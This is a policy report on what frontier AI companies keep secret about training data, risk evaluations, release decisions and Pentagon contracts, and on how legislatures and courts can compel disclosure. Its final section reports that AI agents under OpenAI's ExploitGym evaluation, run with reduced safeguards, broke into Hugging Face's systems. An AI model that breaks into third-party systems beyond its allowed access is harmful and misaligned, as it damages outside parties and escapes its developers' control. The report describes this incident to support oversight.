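# What Frontier AI Companies Do Not Disclose, and How Legislatures Can Compel Disclosure

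## Who can see what inside a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models learn from large quantities of text, images, code and other material instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies produce many records as they build, test and sell these models. Most of the records stay inside the company. Some go to a few outsiders who must keep them confidential, and a smaller share becomes public.

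Legislators, journalists and others who want to hold these companies to account mostly look for records of the data used to train a model, the results of the company's safety tests, how the company decided to release the model, and what governments have bought.

### Four kinds of record

Training data is the material from which a model learns, whether the company bought it, licensed it, scraped it from the web, pirated it or generated it with another model. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it would give no details of how it had built the dataset. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) quotes that passage as an example of open refusal. In 2025, by contrast, IBM named the sources of its licensed data in a report on its Granite 3.3 model that it wrote for the same group of researchers. None of the twelve other companies in that year's survey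 did so.

An internal risk evaluation is a test that a company runs or commissions to learn whether a model can do dangerous things or tends to do them. Outsiders usually see only what the company reports in a system card, a document published with the model that describes selected test results and safeguards. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions as "low", up from "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It also cites outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

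A release decision is the choice to publish a model, restrict it to some users, keep it for internal use or stop its training. Anthropic (2026) announced one in the system card for two earlier products, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are a single model in two configurations. The company explains that it split the release because the model was so capable. The system card thus gives the outcome and a short reason. A committee investigating a release would want the separate record of the argument that led to the decision, including who objected and which test results they had.

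Government contracts differ from the rest because the government has its own copy. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork from agreements that the US Department of Defense signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The outlet had to sue to get the documents, and many were heavily redacted. In an OpenAI contract amended on 27 February 2026, the government blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight".

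### Five audiences

Whether any of these records is secret depends on who wants to see it. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should decide who a disclosure is for, and what decisions it might inform, before they publish more. Their example is an Anthropic report on surveillance, hacking and weapons projects that the company had caught people pursuing with its models. The report is public, but Anthropic wrote it to help governments, security teams and rival developers spot similar threats.

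Company staff see the most, though each employee's access depends on their job. Selected outside assessors see the next most, but only what the company agrees to show them. Some, known as embedded assessors, work inside the company under agreed terms. In 2025, only five of thirteen companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risk. Google, Meta and xAI were among those that did not.

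Executive agencies can get information as customers as well as regulators. In the Pentagon agreements that The Intercept obtained, all four companies agreed to brief the department on their frontier models' performance and to forecast the dangers of future models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House framework that gives the government early access to the most powerful systems. As the title indicates, the government has kept the framework's rules private, so outsiders cannot easily check what the agencies receive or on what terms.

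Legislators have no comparable standing arrangement. When Google was months late with documents it had promised for its Gemini 2.5 model, British lawmakers criticized the company, but they were waiting for the same public release as everyone else. A legislator can request information by letter, but the company may lawfully ignore it. A subpoena is stronger because it legally requires the recipient to produce documents or testify, but in Congress the majority party usually controls its use.

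The public can read what companies and governments choose to release, and can sometimes force them to disclose a little more. In the United States, access usually works roughly as follows.

| Record | Company staff | Selected outside assessors | Executive agencies | Legislators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of training data sources | Teams that built the model | Very rarely | Under a specific law or demand | By agreement or subpoena | A summary at most |
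| Complete results of a risk evaluation | Teams that ran or reviewed it | For tests they took part in | What the company shares or must report | By agreement or subpoena | Selected results in the system card |
| Internal case for a release decision | Mostly senior staff | Rarely | Rarely | By agreement or subpoena | The outcome and a short reason |
| Text of a Pentagon contract | Teams that work on it | No | The Pentagon, in full | From the Pentagon or the company, by agreement or subpoena | Redacted pages, after a lawsuit |

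An assessor who has spent weeks testing a model may know more about its dangers than any official does, yet not know what the Pentagon has ordered from the company that made it. A contracting officer may know what was ordered but not how dangerous the model is.

### Why outsiders see so little

A private company has no general duty to publish its records. If its shares trade on an exchange, it must report its finances and material risks to investors, but that duty does not cover a list of training data or the minutes of a release meeting. Outsiders therefore see what the company volunteers, what specific laws require it to publish, and what leaks or lawsuits reveal.

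Companies can stop volunteering information at any time. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, its main model of 2025. Few laws yet require specific disclosures, and each tends to cover one kind of record. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Information also comes out through leaks. Journalists have reported many deals in which AI companies license text from publishers, which the companies themselves rarely list.

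Litigation can be slow and produce only partial disclosure, as the Pentagon contracts show. The Intercept began with a freedom of information request, which anyone can make for a government body's records, subject to exemptions in the statute. OpenAI is not subject to such requests, so The Intercept could request an OpenAI contract only because the Pentagon held a copy. Even then, the government withheld passages on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI, in a separate case, over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, which is relevant context for its coverage.) Some contracts go unnoticed even though they are in official databases. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* identifies a $3.5 million agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch in a procurement database that requires users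 to log in.

Companies most often justify withholding information by calling it a trade secret. In law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. This definition helps explain the pattern in the table. A company can show a trade secret to an assessor or an agency under a confidentiality agreement and keep its legal protection, but publishing it permanently ends the secrecy.

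*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) records what companies said when they declined to answer its questions. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same stock sentence, saying the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing that an attacker who knew its data sources could plant corrupted material in them, and that competitors and criminals would be able to work out its methods from computing power figures combined with details of a model's design. Outsiders can examine these claims one at a time, which is hard to do with a general claim that information is proprietary. But the claims have limits, since Google and Anthropic both describe publicly how they protect their models from theft, an extremely sensitive subject, and the researchers judged that a company could do this with little or no harm to security.

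Companies also have motives for secrecy that they seldom state. A list of training data is useful evidence for a copyright holder who wants to sue, and a published risk evaluation could help a customer who later suffers harm. Wan and colleagues think these legal risks discourage disclosure. The same risks are a reason to doubt that companies will voluntarily become more open about their training data and risk evaluations.

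### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best measure of what information reaches the public. A team from Stanford, Princeton and MIT, joined by Berkeley in 2025, has published it three times. The researchers use "foundation model" to mean a large model that people can adapt to many uses. Frontier models are the most capable of these.

Each edition scores one flagship model per company on 100 questions, called indicators, answered from the public record. About a third concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another third concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and the rest concern how people use it and the effects of that use. One indicator in the 2025 edition covers the five largest sources of licensed data. Others cover the thresholds at which the company would consider a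 risk unacceptable, or the five largest government contracts for use of the model. A sufficient public answer earns one point and anything less earns nothing, so the maximum is 100.

Two researchers score every answer separately and then discuss their disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 decisions before any discussion. The team then sends each company its provisional scores and invites a reply. All ten companies replied in 2023, and eight contested some of their scores. In 2025 companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each. Almost entirely as a result, scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average.

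| Edition | Companies or groups scored | Who compiled the answers | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (jointly), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

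The average score jumped to 58 in 2024 partly because the researchers changed how they collected information. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the 2023 indicators but asked companies to write their own reports, which could include facts they had never published. This new information accounts for 14.2 of the 58 points. It was still real disclosure, since the researchers published the reports, but companies made it because the researchers had sent them a list of precise questions.

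AI companies disclose least about training data, computing power, how their models are used and how those models affect society, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes the whole industry as opaque on all four. In 2025, companies earned 15 per cent of the points available for disclosing basic properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what went into their models.

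Companies did slightly better on risk evaluations. Only four of the thirteen (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM supplied the code and test questions an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure the model's abilities. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored well because of its ability or because it had already seen the questions.

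Among the companies this subject mainly concerns, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14, an average of 33. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask what is in a product. Their models also cost much less to build. IBM put the cost of one Granite model at about $10 million and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million, while the 2023 edition put the cost of systems like GPT-4 in the hundreds of millions. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do so without hurting its business, because IBM probably has less to lose when a competitor reads the answers.

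### What lies behind the fall from 58 to 40

The average fell from 58 to 40.69 in 2025. The researchers give the new figure as 40 in some places and 41 in others, and they present the drop as a decline in transparency. Companies did withdraw some information, but changes that year to the questions and the list of companies both lowered the average.

Only 9 of the 100 indicators were unchanged. The team wrote 55 new ones and revised the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities in very broad terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for.

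The change of companies matters even more. The published scores of the nine companies in both editions averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged below 22, and several of the developers that dropped out had scored well, including the joint group that had led the table with 85. By this calculation, the change of companies accounts for about eleven points of the seventeen-point fall.

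Companies also put less work into transparency reports than they used to. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to write a report when asked fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that the researchers wrote the reports for Anthropic, Mistral and four other companies themselves. These reports scored about half as high as those written by companies. Some of that gap arises because only the company can add unpublished facts, and some probably because secretive companies are less likely to volunteer.

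None of this fully explains the decline at the frontier companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in both editions, and their average score fell from about 52 to 38. Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Stricter questions cannot be the whole cause, since IBM and Writer answered the same questions and improved by 31 and 16 points. The clearest evidence is that companies stopped disclosing facts about newer models that they had disclosed about earlier ones in 2024. OpenAI had named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power but no longer named any supplier. Meta had stated how many chips it used for training but in 2025 gave only their type. AI21 Labs, despite its high score, stopped publishing the size of its training data.

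### What a score cannot show

The researchers can establish that a company said something publicly, but they have no access to the files they would need to check whether it is true. In the 2024 edition, they acknowledged that they could not even verify that the model a company called its flagship was its most important one. A company could improve its score by choosing the model it was most open about.

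In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary had rated alignment risk "low" while the detailed section rated it "very low", and Anthropic changed the summary to match. An index that awards a point for publishing a risk evaluation would have awarded it both before and after the correction. A reader who compared the two sections would have noticed the discrepancy, and someone with the underlying test results could have judged which rating was right.

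Points are also a weak guide to how useful a disclosure is. A public log of changes to a model counts for as much as a list of licensed data sources, though in 2025 every company had the log and only IBM had the list. The section of the index on releases has one of the highest averages, 69 per cent, but none of its eight indicators covers why a company released a particular model. They deal with matters such as terms of use, version numbers, stages of release and risk thresholds. In some cases a company can earn a point without supplying the information, by stating that it does not have it and naming whoever does, or by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

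The researchers acknowledge that companies may game the index or use a good score to deflect harder questions. In 2025 they noticed that nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of the sample answers they had sent out, though that may only be diligence. The team discloses that Stanford's AI institute has partnerships with IBM and Google, and says these had no effect on the results.

The index counts only public disclosure. A company that gave a government agency the full results of every safety test but published none of them would earn no points for those results. Several companies told the team in 2024 that they share more with their customers than they can publish online. A low score therefore doesn't prove that agencies or customers know as little as the public does, and a legislator who sees one still has to find out whether someone else in government already has the information.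 The index also leaves out models that companies have built but kept for internal use, because the researchers score a single released model for each company.

No 2026 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index appears to have come out by early December 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) is the previous year's edition, now published in a machine learning journal. Its scores cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced.

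## Finding out what a model was trained on

Frontier AI companies train their models on many datasets, which they gather in different ways over several years. An investigator who wants to know what these datasets contain needs an inventory that lists every dataset and gives the same kinds of information about each. None of the largest companies publishes such an inventory for a current model.

### What to ask about a dataset

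Wan and colleagues devote 20 of the 100 questions in their transparency index to training data. Twelve concern how the company acquired it, three how the company processed it, and five its properties, such as size and languages. For an investigation, the useful facts about each dataset are:

- its name and version, and who made or owns the material in it
- how the company got it: by licence, by purchase, by crawling the web, from a pirate site, or by paying people to create it
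- when the company collected it, and when it first trained a model on it
- what any licence permits, and whether that includes training
- what personal data it contains
- what the company filtered out, and why
- whether it includes customers' conversations, from which products and under what privacy settings
- whether another AI model generated it, and which one

How a company got its training material can matter more than what the material is. A company might get the same novel through a licence, a second-hand bookshop or a pirate site, and a US court has already treated those routes differently. Collection dates matter because a website's owner may have started telling crawlers to stay away in a particular month. Filters can indicate what the company knew, because a company filters out material only if it suspects the material is there. Training on output from other models can bring in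 material from datasets the company never held.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to summarize their training data on an official template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market. In its seven pages, OpenAI discloses far more than it did for GPT-4. OpenAI trained the model on text, images, audio and video. Some of this data came from its web crawler, GPTBot, and some from people's use of products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, where their privacy settings allowed it. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, generated synthetic data, as did "third-party models" that OpenAI does not name. Experienced professionals created examples of office work.

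OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. It does not say which of the archive's many versions it used. It ticks the highest range on the form in every category: more than 10 trillion tokens (short fragments of text), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The true figures could be just over those thresholds or a hundred times higher.

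The template has a yes-or-no question about whether the company has signed commercial licences with rightsholders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked that, explaining that its partnerships may include rights to display a partner's content or access to archives that are not public. In response to the question about which web domains supplied the most material, OpenAI lists kinds of site instead, including patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals".

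A reader can still learn something from the form by comparing its answers. OpenAI dates its crawled material from about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015 and introduced GPTBot, the only crawler it names, in 2023. Somebody else may have collected the oldest pages, or the dates may refer to when the pages went online. A committee could ask OpenAI to explain the dates.

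The template requires a company to list any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public datasets it used for one type of content. OpenAI ticks the boxes for public datasets of images, audio and video but lists none. This complies with the rule only if the company used at least 34 public datasets for each of those types, with none above the threshold. That is possible but would be surprising.

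### Would a list of sources give away the recipe?

The companies mainly defend their secrecy on competitive grounds. OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data in 2020 but nothing similar for GPT-4, and Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes the industry's growing secrecy to competition. xAI, which is suing to block a California disclosure law, says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It has since argued that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals what to collect, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

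In February 2023 Meta published a paper on its first LLaMA model that listed seven sources of training data, the share of training drawn from each, and the main steps in cleaning them. By April a group led by the start-up Together had rebuilt the dataset from that description and released it as RedPajama. Other researchers then trained a model on RedPajama that performed about as well as Meta's on most tests.

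But Meta had published more than a list of sources. It also gave the proportions and the cleaning steps, which allowed outsiders to copy the dataset, and no disclosure law discussed here requires both. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) expressly excludes the exact mix of sources and the precise way a company curates its data, to protect trade secrets. Web text is also a smaller part of training than it was in 2023. Models now learn a great deal from synthetic data and from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. A competitor could learn almost nothing about either from a list of websites.

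How much a list reveals to competitors therefore depends on what is on it. Every AI developer knows about Wikipedia and Common Crawl, and any of them can download the same pirated books. But a competitor would learn something if it found out that a company had bought an archive of engineering drawings or hired surgeons to write up cases, and it might do the same. The argument that disclosure helps competitors is weak for the public web, reasonable for data that a company bought or commissioned, and strong for proportions and filters. A committee can take the commercially sensitive entries in confidence and still require the company to publish the rest.

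CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case from an advocacy group that supports the law, objects instead that xAI is claiming personal data and copyrighted works obtained from other people as its own secret. This does not settle the legal question, because a compilation of other people's material can be a trade secret. But it does show that people other than competitors have an interest in the list.

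### Liability, privacy and security

Companies have good reason to fear lawsuits over their training data. Meta's LLaMA paper listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source of training data. In July 2023 the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta and relied on the paper in their complaint. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published later that month, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a list of a million books could in theory expose a company to claims of $150 billion.

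The companies' best argument for secrecy is that courts have not decided when training on copyrighted work is lawful, and that potential damages on this scale could force even a company with a good defence to settle. Those are complaints about the law of damages, which legislators can change directly. Secrecy protects companies that pirated books as much as those that paid for them, and authors cannot enforce their rights if they cannot find out which a company did. Meta's experience shows that a company can be punished for candour while its silent competitors escape, which is an argument for requiring all of them to disclose at once.

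OpenAI has opposed the most direct remedy, which is to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set. In December 2025 its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California lawmakers that they should not impose this requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). Gray pointed instead to the company's growing collaboration with copyright holders, such as its contract with The Associated Press. Such contracts do little for an author or small publisher who has not been offered one.

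Privacy is a good reason to withhold the data itself, but not the names of its sources. Releasing scraped text or customers' conversations would expose people a second time. But people cannot ask a company to delete their data if they don't know it has any, and the European Commission lists helping people with their data protection rights as one purpose of its summary.

Research supports Google's worry that attackers could plant corrupted material in a known source. In 2023 a team that included the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed that attackers could buy expired domains listed in public image datasets and so control what later users downloaded. The team estimated that $60 would have been enough to corrupt 0.01 per cent of one such dataset. The attack works only if the attacker knows the exact addresses and somebody downloads from them again. A company could withhold those addresses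 and still name the archives, books and websites it has already copied.

### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 (text at Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, whether or not users pay. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers them for all the company's systems in roughly 300 words total.

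| What AB 2013 asks for | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data; no names |
| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if need be | "Trillions of tokens" |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
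| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Some "may be" under copyright and some is in the public domain |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | No direct answer beyond the mention of partners |
| 7. Whether it includes personal information | It "may" |
| 8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | It "may" |
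| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| 10. When the developer collected the data | Since about 2018, and continuing |
| 11. When the developer first used the data | 2021 |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes |

Six of the twelve items begin with "whether", so a developer can largely satisfy them with a yes or no. OpenAI gives neither answer for four of those six. It also gives 2018 as the start of collection, which is hard to reconcile with the crawled material from 2013 in its European summary.

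The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to model their filings on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the topics under numbered headings, which makes omissions easier to spot, but it describes its sources just as broadly, as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. A legislative analysis cited by Popular AI identifies California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcing it, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. AB 2013 exempts national security, military and defence systems that a developer offers only to a federal entity, so it would not cover a model built solely for the Pentagon.

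xAI sued at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague to follow, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the reasoning. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. One of his examples was a consumer who wants to know whether a model has learned from particular medical data. The state therefore has to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. On vagueness, he observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

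The ruling was a narrow win for California. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would succeed on its free speech claim, and left open whether high-level summaries are much use to consumers. Filings as thin as OpenAI's could help xAI argue that they are not. But if the state demands more detail to make the summaries useful, it strengthens the trade secret objection.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, took California's side. Its brief, summarized in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court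 had published no decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and developers must comply in the meantime. xAI has posted a summary of its own, which also describes its sources in broad groups.

### The European summary

The EU's template requires more detail. A company must name its large public datasets, its crawlers and, if they are on the market, the models that generated its synthetic data. It must also list the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied. It can describe licensed data much more briefly, on the reasoning that the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know their work was licensed.

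The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office checks whether a company has filled in the form properly, but it will not investigate whether a particular book or article is in the data. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies answer when a rightsholder asks about a particular website.

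For most of the first year, the duty to publish had little effect on the largest developers. OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that the documents accompanying these models described the data only very briefly. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after that model's release and three days before fines became possible. The threat of fines seems to have prompted publication when the legal duty alone had not.

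The public summaries of training data are incomplete. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 by early August, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. The Commission's wording may partly explain this. The template asks for a list of domains, but the accompanying notice describes a summary "in a summarised narrative form", which a company can cite to justify describing types of site instead.

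AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running table of results, now covers 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one and have none. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+. Small developers of open models did much better. The French company Pleias got A+ on both for one of its summaries. The models listed as lacking a summary include four of IBM's Granite models, even though IBM led the 2025 transparency index. These results reflect one research group's reading of the law, and the AI Office may read it differently. According to AIAL, the office is already investigating compliance.

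Requiring companies to fill out a longer disclosure form may not solve the problem. Even a perfect list of domains would do little to help an author find out whether a model was trained on a particular book. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), written largely by Stanford researchers, compares these disclosure rules to nutrition labels and argues that the people who design them have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

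### The TRAIN Act

A bill in the US Congress would address that author's problem. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont introduced the Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act in 2024 and again in July 2025. Under the bill, copyright owners who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could sign a sworn declaration and ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works or records that identify them. If it failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. Copyright owners already use a similar procedure to identify people who post infringing material online.

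The presumption is clever because it gives the company a reason to respond. But the bill has gaps. Owners need some grounds for suspicion before they can request records, which is hard when the company discloses nothing. They would also have to promise to use the records only to protect their own rights, so the public would learn little. Someone worried about their medical history, rather than a work they own, could not use the procedure.

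### What lawsuits brought out

Most of what the public knows about books in training data comes from copyright cases, in which a court can make a company hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued in San Francisco, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup described where Anthropic got its books. Ben Mann, a co-founder, downloaded Books3 in early 2021. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen). The company added at least two million from another pirate library in 2022. Later it bought printed books instead, hiring the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spending many millions of dollars on the books. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

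Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The legal result depended on how Anthropic obtained each copy, which a phrase like "publicly available data" leaves out. He also found that Anthropic had kept pirated books after deciding not to train on them. Neither AB 2013 nor the European template would require Anthropic to disclose those books, since both cover only data that a developer used.

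Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, a figure Wan and colleagues also report. The agreement pays roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 works and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. The class excluded duplicates and books without a timely US copyright registration, so the number of works is far below seven million. The settlement also produced a searchable list of titles, which let authors look up their own books.

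In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the revelations came from internal messages. Meta asked to black out large parts of the record, but Judge Vince Chhabria refused in January 2025. He wrote that the request had nothing to do with competitors and was "designed to avoid negative publicity". The unsealed papers show that staff knew LibGen was a pirate site. One engineer wrote that downloading from such sites on a company laptop did not feel right. According to a memo, the AI team was allowed to use LibGen after taking the question to "MZ", evidently Mark Zuckerberg. The papers also include a warning that press coverage of pirated data could weaken Meta's position with regulators. Chhabria nonetheless ruled for Meta on fair use that June, mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

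The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in December 2023, got access to the training data itself. OpenAI set up two virtual machines on which the newspaper's lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching the data for Times articles. In November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased the search results stored on one of the machines. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, but they had to redo much of the work. Inspection can establish whether a given article is in the data, which no summary can do. But a protective order requires the people who search to keep what they find confidential, so the public sees only what later appears in court filings.

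In the same case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The order stopped covering new conversations in September. In November she ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The logs show what ChatGPT told its users, so they are only indirect evidence of what the model was trained on. A long word-for-word passage from an article in an answer suggests that the model was trained on the article, unless ChatGPT had looked it up online.

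Even a court cannot always recover training data. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI listed two datasets called "Books1" and "Books2" without explaining what they contained. Court documents unsealed in 2024 in a related suit by the Authors Guild showed that OpenAI had deleted both in 2022.

### A specimen request for a dataset inventory

These cases suggest how to word a request. A committee would have missed the pirated books Anthropic kept but did not train on if it had asked only what the company's models were trained on, and it would have missed the datasets OpenAI deleted if it had asked only for those the company now holds. The following text would suit a letter or the schedule of a subpoena.

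> Please provide an inventory of every dataset that the company, or anyone acting for it, has obtained since [date] for possible use in training [models], including models for internal use and datasets that the company rejected, kept without using, or deleted. For each dataset, state its internal name, any public name, and its version; who created it and, as far as the company knows, who owns the rights in its contents; and how the company obtained it, from whom, and at what web address if downloaded. Give the dates on which the company obtained it, first used it and, if applicable, deleted it, with the reason for any deletion. State the licence or terms that applied, and attach a copy. Give the dataset's size before and after filtering for each type of content, and state what each filter removed and why the company applied it. State what kinds of personal data the dataset contains and whether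 any concern children. For customer data, state the product, the type of account and the default privacy setting. For synthetic data, name the model that generated it and that model's developer. List each model that the company trained on the dataset, and at what stage of training. Please also list the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most material, in order of size. Provide all memos and messages in which staff sought, gave or refused approval to obtain data from a source they believed to be unauthorized, with a log of any that the company withholds as legally privileged. Name the employee responsible for the inventory and describe the records they searched. Answer yes, no or "not known" wherever a question allows it, and do not answer "may". If the company considers an entry confidential, it should supply the entry separately and explain what harm publication would cause. This request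 does not seek the datasets themselves, the text of any customer's conversation, or the proportions in which the company mixed its data.

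## Finding out what internal risk evaluations showed

The same model can look harmless or dangerous in an internal risk evaluation, depending on how many attempts it gets, which safeguards are running and how strictly the company grades its answers. Companies publish selected results in system cards but withhold much of the information outsiders would need to interpret them.

### One evaluation from design to publication

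ExploitGym tests whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was running it in July 2026 when the models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this evaluation because OpenAI had to explain the break-in. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

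The evaluation was meant to find out what the models could do and which safeguards they would need before release. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may have no known solution. A model that solved only the other 700 would score 78 per cent. A reader who saw only that percentage would think the model had failed more than a fifth of the tasks that could be solved.

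OpenAI tested several models with reduced safeguards. Some agents (models working on a task by themselves) reasoned for far longer than others, and those agents did most of the damage. A single average score would not show that difference. On 19 July OpenAI began stopping test runs that were still in progress. Anyone reading a score from that month would need to know whether the company counted the stopped runs as failures, repeated them or left them out.

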